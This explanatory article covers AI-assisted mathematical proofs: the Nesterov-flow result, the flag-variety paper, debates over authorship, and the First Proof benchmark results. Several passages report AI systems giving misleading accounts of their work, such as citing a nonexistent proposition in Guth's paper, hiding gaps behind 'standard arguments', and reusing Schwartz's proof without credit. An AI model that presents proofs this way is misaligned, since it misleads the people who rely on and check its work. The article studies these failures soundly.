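Because f is convex, its graph lies above every tangent plane, so the bracket is zero or negative. The energy is also never negative, so it must approach a limit. Specialists had long known this much, and it gives the usual guarantee that the height above the minimum shrinks like 1/t².

The energy also limits how far the ball can get from z. Since E_z never exceeds its starting value, the size of the expression inside the bars never exceeds some number M. Multiplying that expression by t gives the derivative of t²(X − z), so the size of t²(X − z) is at most Mt²/2. Dividing by t² shows that the ball always stays within M/2 of z.

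A path that stays in a limited region must keep coming back close to at least one point, called a cluster point. Since the heights approach the minimum, every cluster point lies on the floor of the bowl. If there is only one, the ball settles there. The proof must still rule out a ball that keeps returning close to two different points, z₁ and z₂.

The new idea is to subtract the energy for z₂ from the energy for z₁. The height term is the same in both, and so is the term with the square of the velocity, so they cancel. Write D for the squared distance from the ball to z₁ minus its squared distance to z₂, and H for the difference between the two energies. What remains is

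tD′ + 2D = H.

The function f no longer appears in the equation. All that remains of it is that H has a limit, because both energies have limits.

A first course in differential equations covers how to solve this. Multiplying both sides by t turns the left side into the derivative of t²D, so

D(t) = (1/t²) × the integral of sH(s) from s = 0 to s = t.

This is half of a weighted average of all the values H has taken so far, with more weight on the recent ones. If H were always 6, D would be 3. If H only approaches 6, D still approaches 3, because the early values count for less and less. So D always has a limit.

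But D cannot have a limit if the ball keeps returning to two different points, z₁ and z₂. Suppose they are 2 units apart. D is about 0 − 4 = −4 when the ball is close to z₁ and about 4 − 0 = 4 when it is close to z₂, so D keeps swinging between about −4 and 4. The same contradiction arises for any distance except zero, so z₁ and z₂ are the same point and the ball settles there.

### Back to Nesterov's actual method

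Computers take separate steps, so Ryu still had to prove the result for the method itself. He and Jang found this part relatively straightforward. They gave ChatGPT the finished proof, stated the theorem they wanted next, and asked it to reuse the ideas. OpenAI Academy reported that a single prompt was enough. Quanta wrote that the second part took a few more days, and Ryu announced it on 24 October, three days after the first. The two reports are consistent if most of that time was spent checking and rewriting.

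The step-by-step proof follows the same plan. Jang and Ryu again take two possible destinations, subtract their energies and define D as before. This gives a rule for each step instead of a differential equation. In the version of the method given above, D moves a fraction 2/(k + 2) of the way towards a target, and the target has a limit because the energies do. The fractions are 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. Although they shrink, their sum is infinite, so D can cover any distance and converges to the same limit as the target. If the fractions shrank like 1/k², their sum would be finite and D might stop short of that limit.

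On the day of the second announcement, the mathematicians Radu Ioan Boţ, Jalal Fadili and Dang-Khoa Nguyen sent Jang and Ryu their own proof for Nesterov's method. They had built on Ryu's post of 21 October but had not used the second announcement. Their result is more general because it also covers spaces with infinitely many dimensions, in a somewhat weaker sense of convergence, and FISTA, a widely used related method that can handle functions with sharp corners.

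Boţ and colleagues called Ryu's first proof of the step-by-step case "unnecessarily convoluted". The published version is much shorter because it uses an existing lemma about sequences like D, which the three had pointed out to Jang and Ryu. The lemma comes from an earlier paper that Boţ co-wrote. Quanta's article doesn't mention the work by Boţ and colleagues, although it is the best evidence that the theorem is right, because they reached the result separately. Their work also suggests that AI did little to speed up the second half, since experts needed at most three days once the key idea was public.

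### Could one prompt have done it?

Ryu's long conversation does not show how much the model needed his guidance. In a later version of the paper, Jang and Ryu reported that a single well-formed prompt about the continuous problem had produced a correct proof on the third try. Direct attempts at the step-by-step problem failed.

This makes the twelve hours look less necessary, but someone had to know what to ask. Ryu's decision to start with smooth motion, which is standard advice among specialists in his field, turned out to be essential. He could also write a better prompt once he knew the statement was true and a short proof existed. Three tries are too few to tell how often the prompt would work.

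Jang and Ryu also printed a ChatGPT proof in an appendix and presented it as correct, but it contains a false step. Like the main proof, it subtracts the two energies. It then needs moments when the ball is close to each destination and t times its speed is close to zero. To find them, it relies on the false claim that the integral of t|X′|² over all time is finite.

That claim is false for some convex functions. Ryu (2026), in *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer*, constructed one that is smooth enough for the equation to make sense but for which the integral is infinite. Jang and Ryu had suspected this could happen and said so in the introduction to the version that contains the appendix.

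The appendix proof also has a smaller mistake. It treats t|X′|² as large whenever t|X′| is large, but at t = 100 with a speed of 0.01, t|X′| is 1 and t|X′|² is only 0.01.

Neither mistake affects the theorem, because the main proof solves the equation for D and never uses the integral. The same approach can also repair the ChatGPT proof. Its conclusion and central idea were right, but it went wrong at a technical step that sounded routine, and two specialists who knew the problem thoroughly still printed it.

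### The claim that Jang and Ryu withdrew

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, claimed more than the final one. It also discussed the case of friction r/t with r less than 3, where the ball meets less resistance.

If r is 1 or less, the ball may never settle. The October version showed this with the function from earlier, which is flat between −1 and 1. On the flat stretch, only friction acts, and the ball's speed falls in proportion to 1/t^r. If r is at most 1, a ball slowing at this rate would travel an infinite distance, so it always reaches the other side of the flat stretch. It then climbs the far slope, rolls back and crosses again, forever. If r is more than 1, the distance is finite, and the ball can come to rest on the flat stretch.

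Jang and Ryu claimed that for r between 1 and 3, the ball does settle as long as the floor of the bowl has limited size. They produced their proof the same way as the one for Nesterov's method, by giving ChatGPT the case r = 3 and asking it to adapt the argument. They later withdrew the claim, explaining that it had relied on an LLM argument they had not checked carefully and that an error invalidated it.

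The last step of the October proof shows how such an error can hide. Take r = 2. The same subtraction now leads to

D(t) = (a constant)/t + (2/t) × the integral of sH(s) up to time t.

When r = 3, the integral grows no faster than t² and the formula divides it by t², so the two balance. Here the formula divides by only t. If H had a limit other than zero, D would grow without end, which is impossible because the ball stays in a limited region. So H must approach zero, and the argument is sound up to this point. The next step in the October proof was to infer that D approaches zero too.

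That does not follow. For example, H(s) = cos(log s)/s approaches zero, but the integral is then half of t(cos(log t) + sin(log t)), and D keeps swinging between about −1.4 and 1.4. Perhaps no real bowl produces such an H, but nothing in the proof ruled it out.

The authors had also wanted to show that the ball stays in a limited region when the floor is infinitely large. ChatGPT could not prove this, so they went over the problem themselves, failed to find an argument and left it open. They seem to have looked harder at the model's failure than at its apparent success. They were also in a hurry, and wrote in the October version that they were releasing it quickly because the posts on X had attracted so much attention.

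Quanta's article, published almost six months after the first version, leaves all this out. It reports that ChatGPT made many mistakes and that Ryu caught them, but he and Jang missed one that ended up in a public paper. This happened within the same few days that they got the correct theorem, and they used much the same method for both. The 80% figure is therefore more worrying, because it counts only the errors they noticed.

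Jang and Ryu now describe the range of r between 1 and 3 as completely open, and no later paper seems to have settled it. In May, *Trajectory convergence and $o(t^{-2})$ rates for Nesterov accelerated primal-dual dynamics* (2026) reviewed the known results and listed convergence only for r greater than 3 and for r = 3.

### How hard was the problem?

Ryu told Quanta that the result was neither the most creative nor the most complicated piece of mathematics, "but certainly it wasn't that easy". He thought a top optimization journal could publish it even if AI had played no part, and he said he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution.

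The proof looks easy. Its new part takes about a page and uses only calculus that a second-year student would know. Boţ and colleagues called it "surprisingly simple", so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that nobody had tried very hard to find one before.

Attouch and several co-authors had published a series of papers on this equation and closely related ones, and had solved every case with r greater than 3. Ryu, who has worked in optimization for 15 years, had tried for 40 hours without success.

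In his April 2026 paper, Ryu gives a good explanation for why experts were stuck. The proofs for r greater than 3 show that certain integrals are finite, including the integral of t|X′|² that the ChatGPT proof in the appendix relied on. Ryu showed that at r = 3 those integrals can be infinite even though the ball settles down, so experts who naturally tried the same method there were trying to prove something false. Anyone who happened to try the subtraction instead would have found the problem easy.

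Ryu's method suits that kind of problem. A model that quickly proposes many different approaches has a fair chance of finding a short one that specialists overlooked, and an expert can check a one-page argument in an evening. Ryu could not have read a dozen failed hundred-page proofs in three nights, so his success is weak evidence that the method would work on problems that need a long argument. It is also a single case, and mathematicians who got nothing from three evenings with ChatGPT had no reason to write a paper about it.

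The April paper also shows how soon this way of working changed. Its main result is that the ball can travel an infinite distance on its way to the lowest point. In the paper's example, the bowl is perfectly round near the bottom, and a slight sideways push further up sets the ball circling. Near the bottom, friction reduces the ball's angular momentum in proportion to 1/t³, but never to zero. The ball spirals inwards, and its path length grows at least in proportion to log log t, which increases without limit but very slowly. When t is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, log log t is only about 5.4.

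By then Ryu was working at OpenAI, and he wrote that an internal model had produced all the proofs. His part was to digest them and make the write-up clearer.

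## When people and AI find a proof together, who gets the credit?

Ernest Ryu is the only author of his April 2026 paper, although a model produced its proofs. Credit is harder to divide when people and AI each supply part of an argument, as with a theorem about spheres and "flag varieties" that five mathematicians posted in January 2026. Their paper, *The Motivic Class of the Space of Genus 0 Maps* (Bryan, Elek and colleagues, 2026), describes step by step what they did and what Google's Gemini did.

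Jim Bryan, Balázs Elek and Ravi Vakil brought the problem. Vakil works at Stanford and was president of the American Mathematical Society when Quanta's article appeared. The other two authors, Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, were working at Google DeepMind.

### Maps from a sphere to a flag variety

A flag in three-dimensional space is a line through the origin together with a plane that contains it. In higher dimensions, the plane also lies inside a three-dimensional space, and so on up to one dimension below the whole space. A flag variety is the space of all such flags, with one point for each flag.

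A map from a sphere to a flag variety assigns a flag to every point of the sphere. You can picture a line and a plane that turn together as you move around the sphere. The mathematicians were interested in maps that polynomials can describe. For example, if we treat the sphere as the complex numbers s plus a point at infinity, the line could point along (s, 1, 0), and the plane could be everything perpendicular to (1, −s, s²). Multiplying the matching entries of these two vectors and adding the results gives s − s + 0 = 0, so the line always lies in the plane.

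The degree is the highest power of s that appears, here 1 for the line and 2 for the plane. In general, a map has one degree for each member of the chain. The mathematicians also fixed the flag at the point at infinity.

Quanta Magazine calls these maps "embeddings", which is not quite right, because an embedding never sends two points to the same place and many of these maps do. For example, in two dimensions a flag is a line, and the line along (s², 1) is the same at s = 2 and s = −2.

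All the maps with given degrees form a space in which a small change to the coefficients gives a nearby map. In 1994 the topologists Boyer, Hurtubise, Mann and Milgram proved that as the degrees grow, this space looks more and more like the space of all continuous maps, including those that no polynomial describes. In 2025 Bryan and Elek showed that the space already has the expected shape, apart from some fine detail, when the degrees are as small as possible without any two being equal. Other examples also agreed with the limit. Nobody had expected such a close match at low degrees. Vakil told Quanta that it was "not supposed to happen until you reached infinity".

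### The theorem and its condition

For flags in a space of n + 1 dimensions, call the degrees d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, starting with the largest member of the chain. The theorem applies when they are strictly decreasing, so that d₁ > d₂ > … > dₙ > 0. It states that

[space of maps] = [GLₙ × A^(D − n²)], where D = 2(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

GLₙ is the set of n × n matrices that have an inverse, and A^k is ordinary k-dimensional space. The square brackets mean that the two sides agree in a cut-and-paste sense, which is weaker than having the same shape. If you cut a shape into two pieces, the bracket of the whole is the sum of the brackets of the pieces.

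The two sides therefore have the same number of points over any finite field. The smallest such field has only the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Over this field, for flags in three dimensions with degree 1 for the line and 2 for the plane, there are six possible moving lines, and each lies in four possible moving planes, so there are 24 maps. The formula gives the same number, since six of the 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones have an inverse, D is 6, and 6 × 2^(6 − 4) = 24.

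The formula can fail if two neighbouring degrees are equal. If the line and the plane both have degree 1, four of the six lines lie in two planes each and the other two lie in none, which makes eight maps. The formula would give 6 × 2^(4 − 4) = 6. It fails because the number of planes depends on which line you choose.

The theorem also doesn't fully explain the surprise. Even for strictly decreasing degrees, the space of maps can have a different shape from the limit, as in Bryan and colleagues' example of degree-2 maps from a sphere to itself. They proved early agreement in what you get by cutting and counting, and they conjecture that a finer measurement, rational cohomology, agrees as well.

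### What the people and the AI each did

Bryan, Elek and Vakil started with the counting version of the theorem. They had strong numerical evidence for it from Macaulay2, a conventional algebra program, but no proof. They turned the problem into a ladder of smaller problems for the AI. In one early ladder, they first asked the model to explain what the degrees meant, to make sure it had understood. The next problems covered flags in two dimensions with degree 1, 2 or 3, and then flags in three dimensions with degrees 2 and 3. Sometimes they gave the AI the whole ladder at once, and sometimes one problem at a time, along with its own correct answers to earlier ones.

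They used DeepThink, the reasoning system Google had entered in the Olympiad, and FullProof, an unpublished system Salafatinos had built on Gemini. Neither had access to the internet or search tools.

The systems soon solved the three-dimensional case for every pair of degrees that the theorem allows. But they could not extend the argument to higher dimensions, even when they had their own correct solutions to work from.

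The paper prints FullProof's solution for three dimensions, which describes each map by two lists of three polynomials, like those in the example above. The solution counts every pair of lists that fit together, then removes the pairs in which either list has a common factor. It also shows that once you choose a line, the number of lists you can try for the plane depends only on the two degrees. Vakil told Quanta that the proof was "very elegant, correct, beautifully written" and that he and his colleagues could follow it line by line. The proof leaves one step to "a standard argument", but that step is correct.

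The authors saw that something similar should hold in any dimension. If the number of ways to add the next member of a flag never depends on the earlier choices, you can count the flags by multiplying the numbers for each step, as in 6 × 4 = 24. The AI had found the key step in three dimensions but had not identified it as a starting point for the general problem.

They then wrote a new prompt with three questions:

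1. How many maps are there if you keep track only of the line?
2. Once you have chosen the line, how many ways are there to add a plane?
3. How many maps are there to the full flag variety?

The middle question reveals the strategy but not the answer. With hints like this, the systems proved the counting version in every dimension. The authors then showed them the successful solutions and asked for the stronger cut-and-paste version, which the systems also proved. When the authors asked whether the key step would still hold for the shapes themselves, the AI found a counterexample.

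Quanta reports that Vakil and his colleagues sketched a proof of the general case and asked the AI to fill in the details, which makes the human contribution to this stage sound larger than the printed prompt suggests. That prompt contains only three questions in a helpful order, with no sketch of a proof. However, they tried many prompts, and another series of questions included the general form of the key step as a conjecture.

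The published proof is different again, because the authors wrote the paper from scratch, apart from some AI output quoted in an appendix. Some of their proofs resemble the AI's only in outline, so the appendix is a better guide to the quality of the AI's mathematics.

### Whose idea was it?

Vakil thought the most important moment was the proof of the simpler case, because its clarity gave the authors their new idea. "Who is that idea due to?" he asked, wondering whether they or the model deserved the credit.

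He was also unsure whether he had needed the model. "I believe I would have come up with the proof given enough time," he told Quanta. Then he hesitated, said he wasn't sure, and suggested he might have found a clumsier proof. Finally he said that "very possibly" there would have been no paper without the AI.

The paper gives some support to his first answer. Its proofs use techniques from a 2015 paper that Vakil wrote with Melanie Matchett Wood, so he already knew many of the tools, and the final argument is short. But he and his colleagues still had no proof when they turned to Gemini, even though they had a conjecture and good numerical evidence. Ryu had spent 40 hours failing to solve his problem without AI. There is no similar figure for the flag problem, so it is impossible to say how much longer it would have taken without Gemini.

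The idea may also owe something to other mathematicians. In 2016 Benson Farb and Jesse Wolfson published a theorem that implies a special case of the key step, and Bryan and colleagues acknowledge many similarities between the proofs. They think Gemini probably saw that paper in training. They compared the AI's output with the earlier work they knew and decided that it was not especially close to any of it. They judged that the model had combined "synthesis, retrieval, generalization and innovation".

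This is a reasonable judgement by people who know the field, but they could not inspect the training data. GPT-5 had earlier given a group of researchers a proof that turned out to be identical to one Noga Alon had already posted. Turning off a model's internet access does not rule out this kind of duplication.

### Ideas, responsibility and authorship

Much of the disagreement about credit comes from using the word for several things: having an idea, being responsible for whether the proof is correct, and being listed as an author, which mathematicians usually take to mean the other two.

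The key idea in the flag paper came partly from the AI, and the authors say so plainly, but they also write that they are responsible for the correctness of the arguments "in the usual way". When an anonymous referee noticed that an argument in an earlier version worked only over certain number systems, the authors had to fix it, regardless of who had first thought of it. All the listed authors are people, including the one who built FullProof.

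Ellenberg and colleagues handled a similar situation differently in their preprint on Bruhat intervals, posted a few days earlier. They acknowledge the "essential contributions" of Google DeepMind's Adam Wagner, but write that they cannot name him as a coauthor "for technical reasons", which they don't explain. They also thank AlphaEvolve for "stimulating discussions", which is probably a joke. Two DeepMind employees coauthored the other paper while Wagner could not be listed as an author of this one, so author lists are an unreliable guide to who did the work, even among humans.

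The problem of assigning credit now affects many more papers. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that 6% of that month's preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### The case for human authors only

The most widely supported statement on the question is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 people published it the following June. One of them was Johannes Schmitt, whose theorem several models had proved without human help. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which has more than 2,600 signatures.

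Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the working group wrote that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Part of the argument is that the two go together. Mathematicians trust published results partly because particular people put their names to them and answer for the mistakes. A reader commenting on *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the mathematician Michael Harris's blog Silicon Reckoner, argued that accountability works only if it can affect whoever is held accountable, and that software is unaffected by blame.

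Another reason the declaration gives is that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Models learn from published mathematics and often fail to cite the work they draw on. If a paper credits only the model, the people whose methods the model used get no credit. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a similar complaint from the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo. He found it unfortunate that someone had to reverse engineer examples found by Claude to show that they relied on work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun.

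The declaration therefore asks authors to actively look for the sources behind an AI-assisted result, to say so if they cannot find them, and to disclose which tools they used. The flag paper does most of this. Its authors name the systems, print prompts and output, and discuss which earlier papers the model might have learned from.

The declaration is less convincing when a model has done nearly everything. Suppose someone types in a conjecture, receives a correct proof and checks it. That person can take responsibility for the proof, but did not think of it. An author list with only that person's name would look the same as one for a proof that took its author ten years. Disclosure helps only those who read past the first page, and a hiring committee looking at a list of publications may not.

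Harris, who helped write the declaration, accepts that its position does not follow from the concept of an author. He calls it a political statement, and in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* he explains that he means "political" in Aristotle's sense, concerning the common good. Seen this way, the declaration is a proposal about how mathematicians should organise their profession. Its supporters could defend it even if they agreed that a model had come up with every step of a proof.

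### The company or the model as author

OpenAI's paper disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI explained this by calling the result an achievement of the whole company. He said it would be wrong to single out the few people at the end of the process who had prompted the model and checked the proof. The blog's author agreed in this case.

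Bubeck has a point, since the people who trained the model probably contributed more to the proof than the person who typed the prompt. But by the same reasoning, the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from also deserve credit, and naming only OpenAI leaves them out.

OpenAI later gave another reason in a statement about ten further results, which Harris quotes in his Silicon Reckoner post. It said that "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent what the system had done. OpenAI's staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. One of the declaration's authors told Harris that it was "extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI's description of who did what may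 be accurate even though the company benefits when a system it sells gets the credit.

Lean also weakens the argument from responsibility. If a computer has checked every step, readers have less need for someone to vouch for the logic. They still need someone to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and to cite earlier work properly.

Anthropic goes further and lists its model Claude as the author, as Quanta reported in November 2026 in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* The best argument for this is that it is honest about where the ideas came from. According to Harris, several mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Another reader of his blog proposed a compromise, in which a paper could list an AI as a coauthor while the human authors took responsibility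 for everything in it. The author list would then credit the AI, and someone would still answer for mistakes. This would have fairly described what happened with the flag paper, but it would not have told readers how much the model had done, and it would still have left out Farb and Wolfson.

Most publishers would currently reject all of these alternatives. Computational Complexity notes that these publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, also rules out collective authorship, so a company's name would not be enough either. Its authors must be identifiable people who have made substantial intellectual contributions and take full responsibility for the paper. If an AI system has produced the whole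 argument, it is hard to say who meets that standard. The people who prepared the manuscript might, but they would then be credited with a proof that they say they did not find.

Some mathematicians think the profession should care less about who owns a result. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman argues that AI-generated proofs will probably multiply faster than human ones, so credit for human work may be diluted whatever the rules say. He adds that none of the declaration's recommendations addresses this. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They want universities to judge mathematicians more by their talks, discussions and oral examinations, and less by papers alone. That would suit a case like Vakil's, where nobody can say exactly who had the idea but an hour's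 conversation would show who understands it. It would also take evaluators much longer than reading a list of publications, which they can do in a few minutes.

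## How often is AI right when independent mathematicians choose the questions?

Schmitt, Ryu, Vakil and the Bruhat team all had results to publish because AI had helped them. Mathematicians who fail with the same models rarely write papers about it, so ten published successes could come from 12 attempts or 1,000. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

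They list other gaps, most of which they take from a lecture by Tao. Announcements often leave out how many attempts a solution took and what the computing cost. Readers cannot tell how much an expert steered the model, or how much of the answer was already in its training data. Different models are also seldom tested on the same problems, so it is hard to compare them.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao turns the claim that AI can do research into a template, in which each "some" is a blank to fill in: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will be able to do some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether AI can do research mathematics, because they fill in the blanks differently.

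In a fair test, the organisers fix the questions in advance and choose ones whose answers nobody has published. They also rule out human help or disclose it, have specialists read the proofs, and report failures as well as successes. First Proof has come close to meeting these conditions, though not on its first attempt.

### The first batch, February 2026

Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research, at most one from each team member. Most came from lemmas in larger papers. One asked whether every network contains a fairly large group of points that are only weakly connected to one another, in a precise algebraic sense. For each question, the team had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never been online. The team posted the answers in encrypted form and made them readable on 13 February, about a week after posting the questions.

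Anyone could enter, and participants ran their own systems. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but did not check how much people had helped the AI, and they did not set up formal grading. They described the batch as an experiment that would help them design a proper benchmark.

This is partly why several different scores are in circulation. Quanta Magazine reported in April that AI had solved over half of the problems. The Harvard Mathematics Department put the combined total at "at least six of 10". The most detailed account is Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, which gives separate figures for different systems:

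| Systems | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Best public models, in the organisers' own tests | 2 |
| Public efforts in total, including groups that made several models check one another | 3 |
| OpenAI's entry | 5 |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |
| OpenAI and Google together | up to 8, some perhaps only partly |

"Over half" is therefore true of Aletheia alone and of the two companies together, but not of OpenAI alone or of any model an ordinary mathematician could use at the time. If the combined total was eight, the two companies' solutions overlapped on only three problems.

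The companies' scores also come from different procedures. Google's team said there had been "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI wrote that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit, and that its process was less clean than in a properly controlled evaluation. Choosing among attempts can raise a score considerably. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and a person who can recognise a correct solution can submit that one.

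Daniel Litt, who wrote a widely read essay in response to the results, told Scientific American that the models had solved perhaps eight problems between them but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Abouzaid said the team had learned how hard it can be to check the answers.

### The second batch: four systems and thirty referees

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and gives a verdict on every solution. Each system had to use models that were publicly available by 28 May 2026. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them, with no further human input.

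The problems came from other mathematicians, who had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. These contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project and stated in advance how hard and how new their arguments were. A specialist then checked each human proof. Such checks are useful because answer keys can be wrong. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed its FrontierMath benchmark and found errors in 42% of the 350 problems.

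The organisers also tried the candidate problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. The organisers discarded only two problems at this stage, both because the answer followed quickly from published work, so this screening probably did little to make the test harder than a typical sample of lemmas.

Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call an AI model many times and have it check and revise its work. Johannes Schmitt helped develop ProofCouncil, and Tao helped lead the UCLA team. The fourth system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt from OpenAI that asked for a complete and rigorous proof.

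They produced 39 solutions, because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil with no answer to problem 6. The organisers hid the systems' identities behind animal names, and two or three of the 30 referees read each solution. The editors then gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. Referees were to call a mathematical error minor only if they trusted a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

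| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed, and only five of those were essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but no single system solved all seven. To get all seven, someone would have had to run at least two systems and work out which answers to believe.

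The UCLA harness got passing grades on the same five problems as ChatGPT and cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil did better than ChatGPT on problems 3 and 5, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved problem 6 too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, therefore gave the best score as "six or seven". *ProofCouncil* (2026), the developers' paper, leaves out problem 6 and compares ProofCouncil's six successes on the other nine problems with ChatGPT's four. Technical trouble corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model, so its score may be too low.

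No mathematician took the test, so it cannot support Nature's report that the models fell short of top mathematicians' problem-solving skills. Each contributor had solved one problem in their own field, and very few people could have solved five of the ten in a day.

The time people had spent on a problem poorly predicted how well AI would do. Problem 6, about the algebra of weighted trees, came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians, but ChatGPT solved it for $11. Larry Guth solved problem 4 in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it, but no system made substantial progress. The contributors of problem 8 thought an advanced graduate student could solve it and gave a strong AI system a 40–50% chance of a correct proof, but all four systems failed.

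### What the referees found wrong

The referees often complained that AI proofs covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest one. ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 spent a long time on easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that justified the claim by "standard arguments" and cited well-known but unrelated books and papers. At a similar point, ProofCouncil used a "fact" that nobody had proved in general. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time thinking about how to prove it.

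On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost the same as the one it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, who had set the problem, and gave a proposition number, but the paper contains no such result. The rest of the proof followed trivially from the theorem, so a reader who trusted the citation would have found no fault in it.

Problem 3 is an example of how such a citation can make an answer look more complete than it is. You have several coins that each land heads with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. You toss the coins and add up the weights of those that land heads. The question is for which values of p this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

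The inequality fails for three coins of equal weight with p = 0.4. One head gives a total of 1/3, which is too low, so you need at least two. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. The same three coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. The inequality may well hold for every p up to 1/3, but the contributors could prove this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both attempted proofs for the whole range up to 1/3. Each attempt relied on two lemmas cited to published work, but the referees could not find them there. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas, and one of ChatGPT's lemmas was slightly stronger than a conjecture that is still open. ProofCouncil's answer was much narrower. It showed where the inequality fails and proved it for p = 1/k and, when k is at least 6, for p = 2/k. The result for p = 2/k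 appears to be new. The answer passed, although neither it nor the human solution settles the question completely.

Another common fault was using published work without credit. Problem 2 grew out of Richard Schwartz's proof that a strip of paper must be at least √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to be twisted into a Möbius band. For the test, he recast the problem for surfaces made of flat triangles that can stretch and shrink, so that no one could simply quote his theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness even reused his labels, B, T, D and H, without citing him. The UCLA answer did cite two earlier authors, and a referee, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not [cited]."

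Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a person had submitted it. All three still passed, because the rules did not allow referees to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad citations. The pass rates therefore measure how often the mathematics was right or nearly right, not how many of the papers a journal would have accepted.

### A proof that impressed the referees

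ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 was correct and new. The problem concerns an equation that you can picture as a string fixed at both ends. Random kicks jostle the string at every point and every moment, and it gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. Over time, the string may settle into a stable statistical pattern, in which the probability of finding it in any given range of shapes no longer changes. The task was to prove or disprove that at most one such pattern exists.

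The extra push acts only at a single height, which makes it too irregular for the usual methods. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that there is only one pattern. One of them, Jonathan Mattingly, wrote that the proof had required some people who knew how to prove uniqueness and others who knew how to make the necessary estimates.

ProofCouncil first bounded the total effect of the pushes, using the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool that controls the sum of many small random contributions. This let it treat the pushes as a small disturbance to an ordinary random string, whose long-run behaviour is well understood. The human proof also used estimates from a sewing lemma, but differently, and it compared strings only in the long run, whereas ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result that already holds after a finite time. All three referees rated the solution,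 which cost $313, essentially flawless, though they wanted clearer writing.

ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof of problem 5, but it misquoted a theorem, treating a property that holds for almost every starting shape as if it held for every one. The referees noted that a non-expert would struggle to find this error. ProofCouncil relied mainly on the same model, so the difference in their results probably came from repeated checking and revision, or from luck.

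### The third batch, October 2026

First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third batch on 14 October. The organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so bad citations now showed in the scores even when a proof was correct.

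ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores: the harness MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Humanize cost about $2,000 in total, and all its answers contained major errors. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

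MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but did worse than the same model tested directly, so a harness can apparently make results worse as well as better. For mathematicians without much money, the $36 result may be the most important one. That system cost less than $4 per problem and was right more often than any system in June, on problems that could have longer proofs.

The organisers also began to penalise wrong answers, scoring correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, which should have made its other answers more reliable, but only three of its five answers were right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right.

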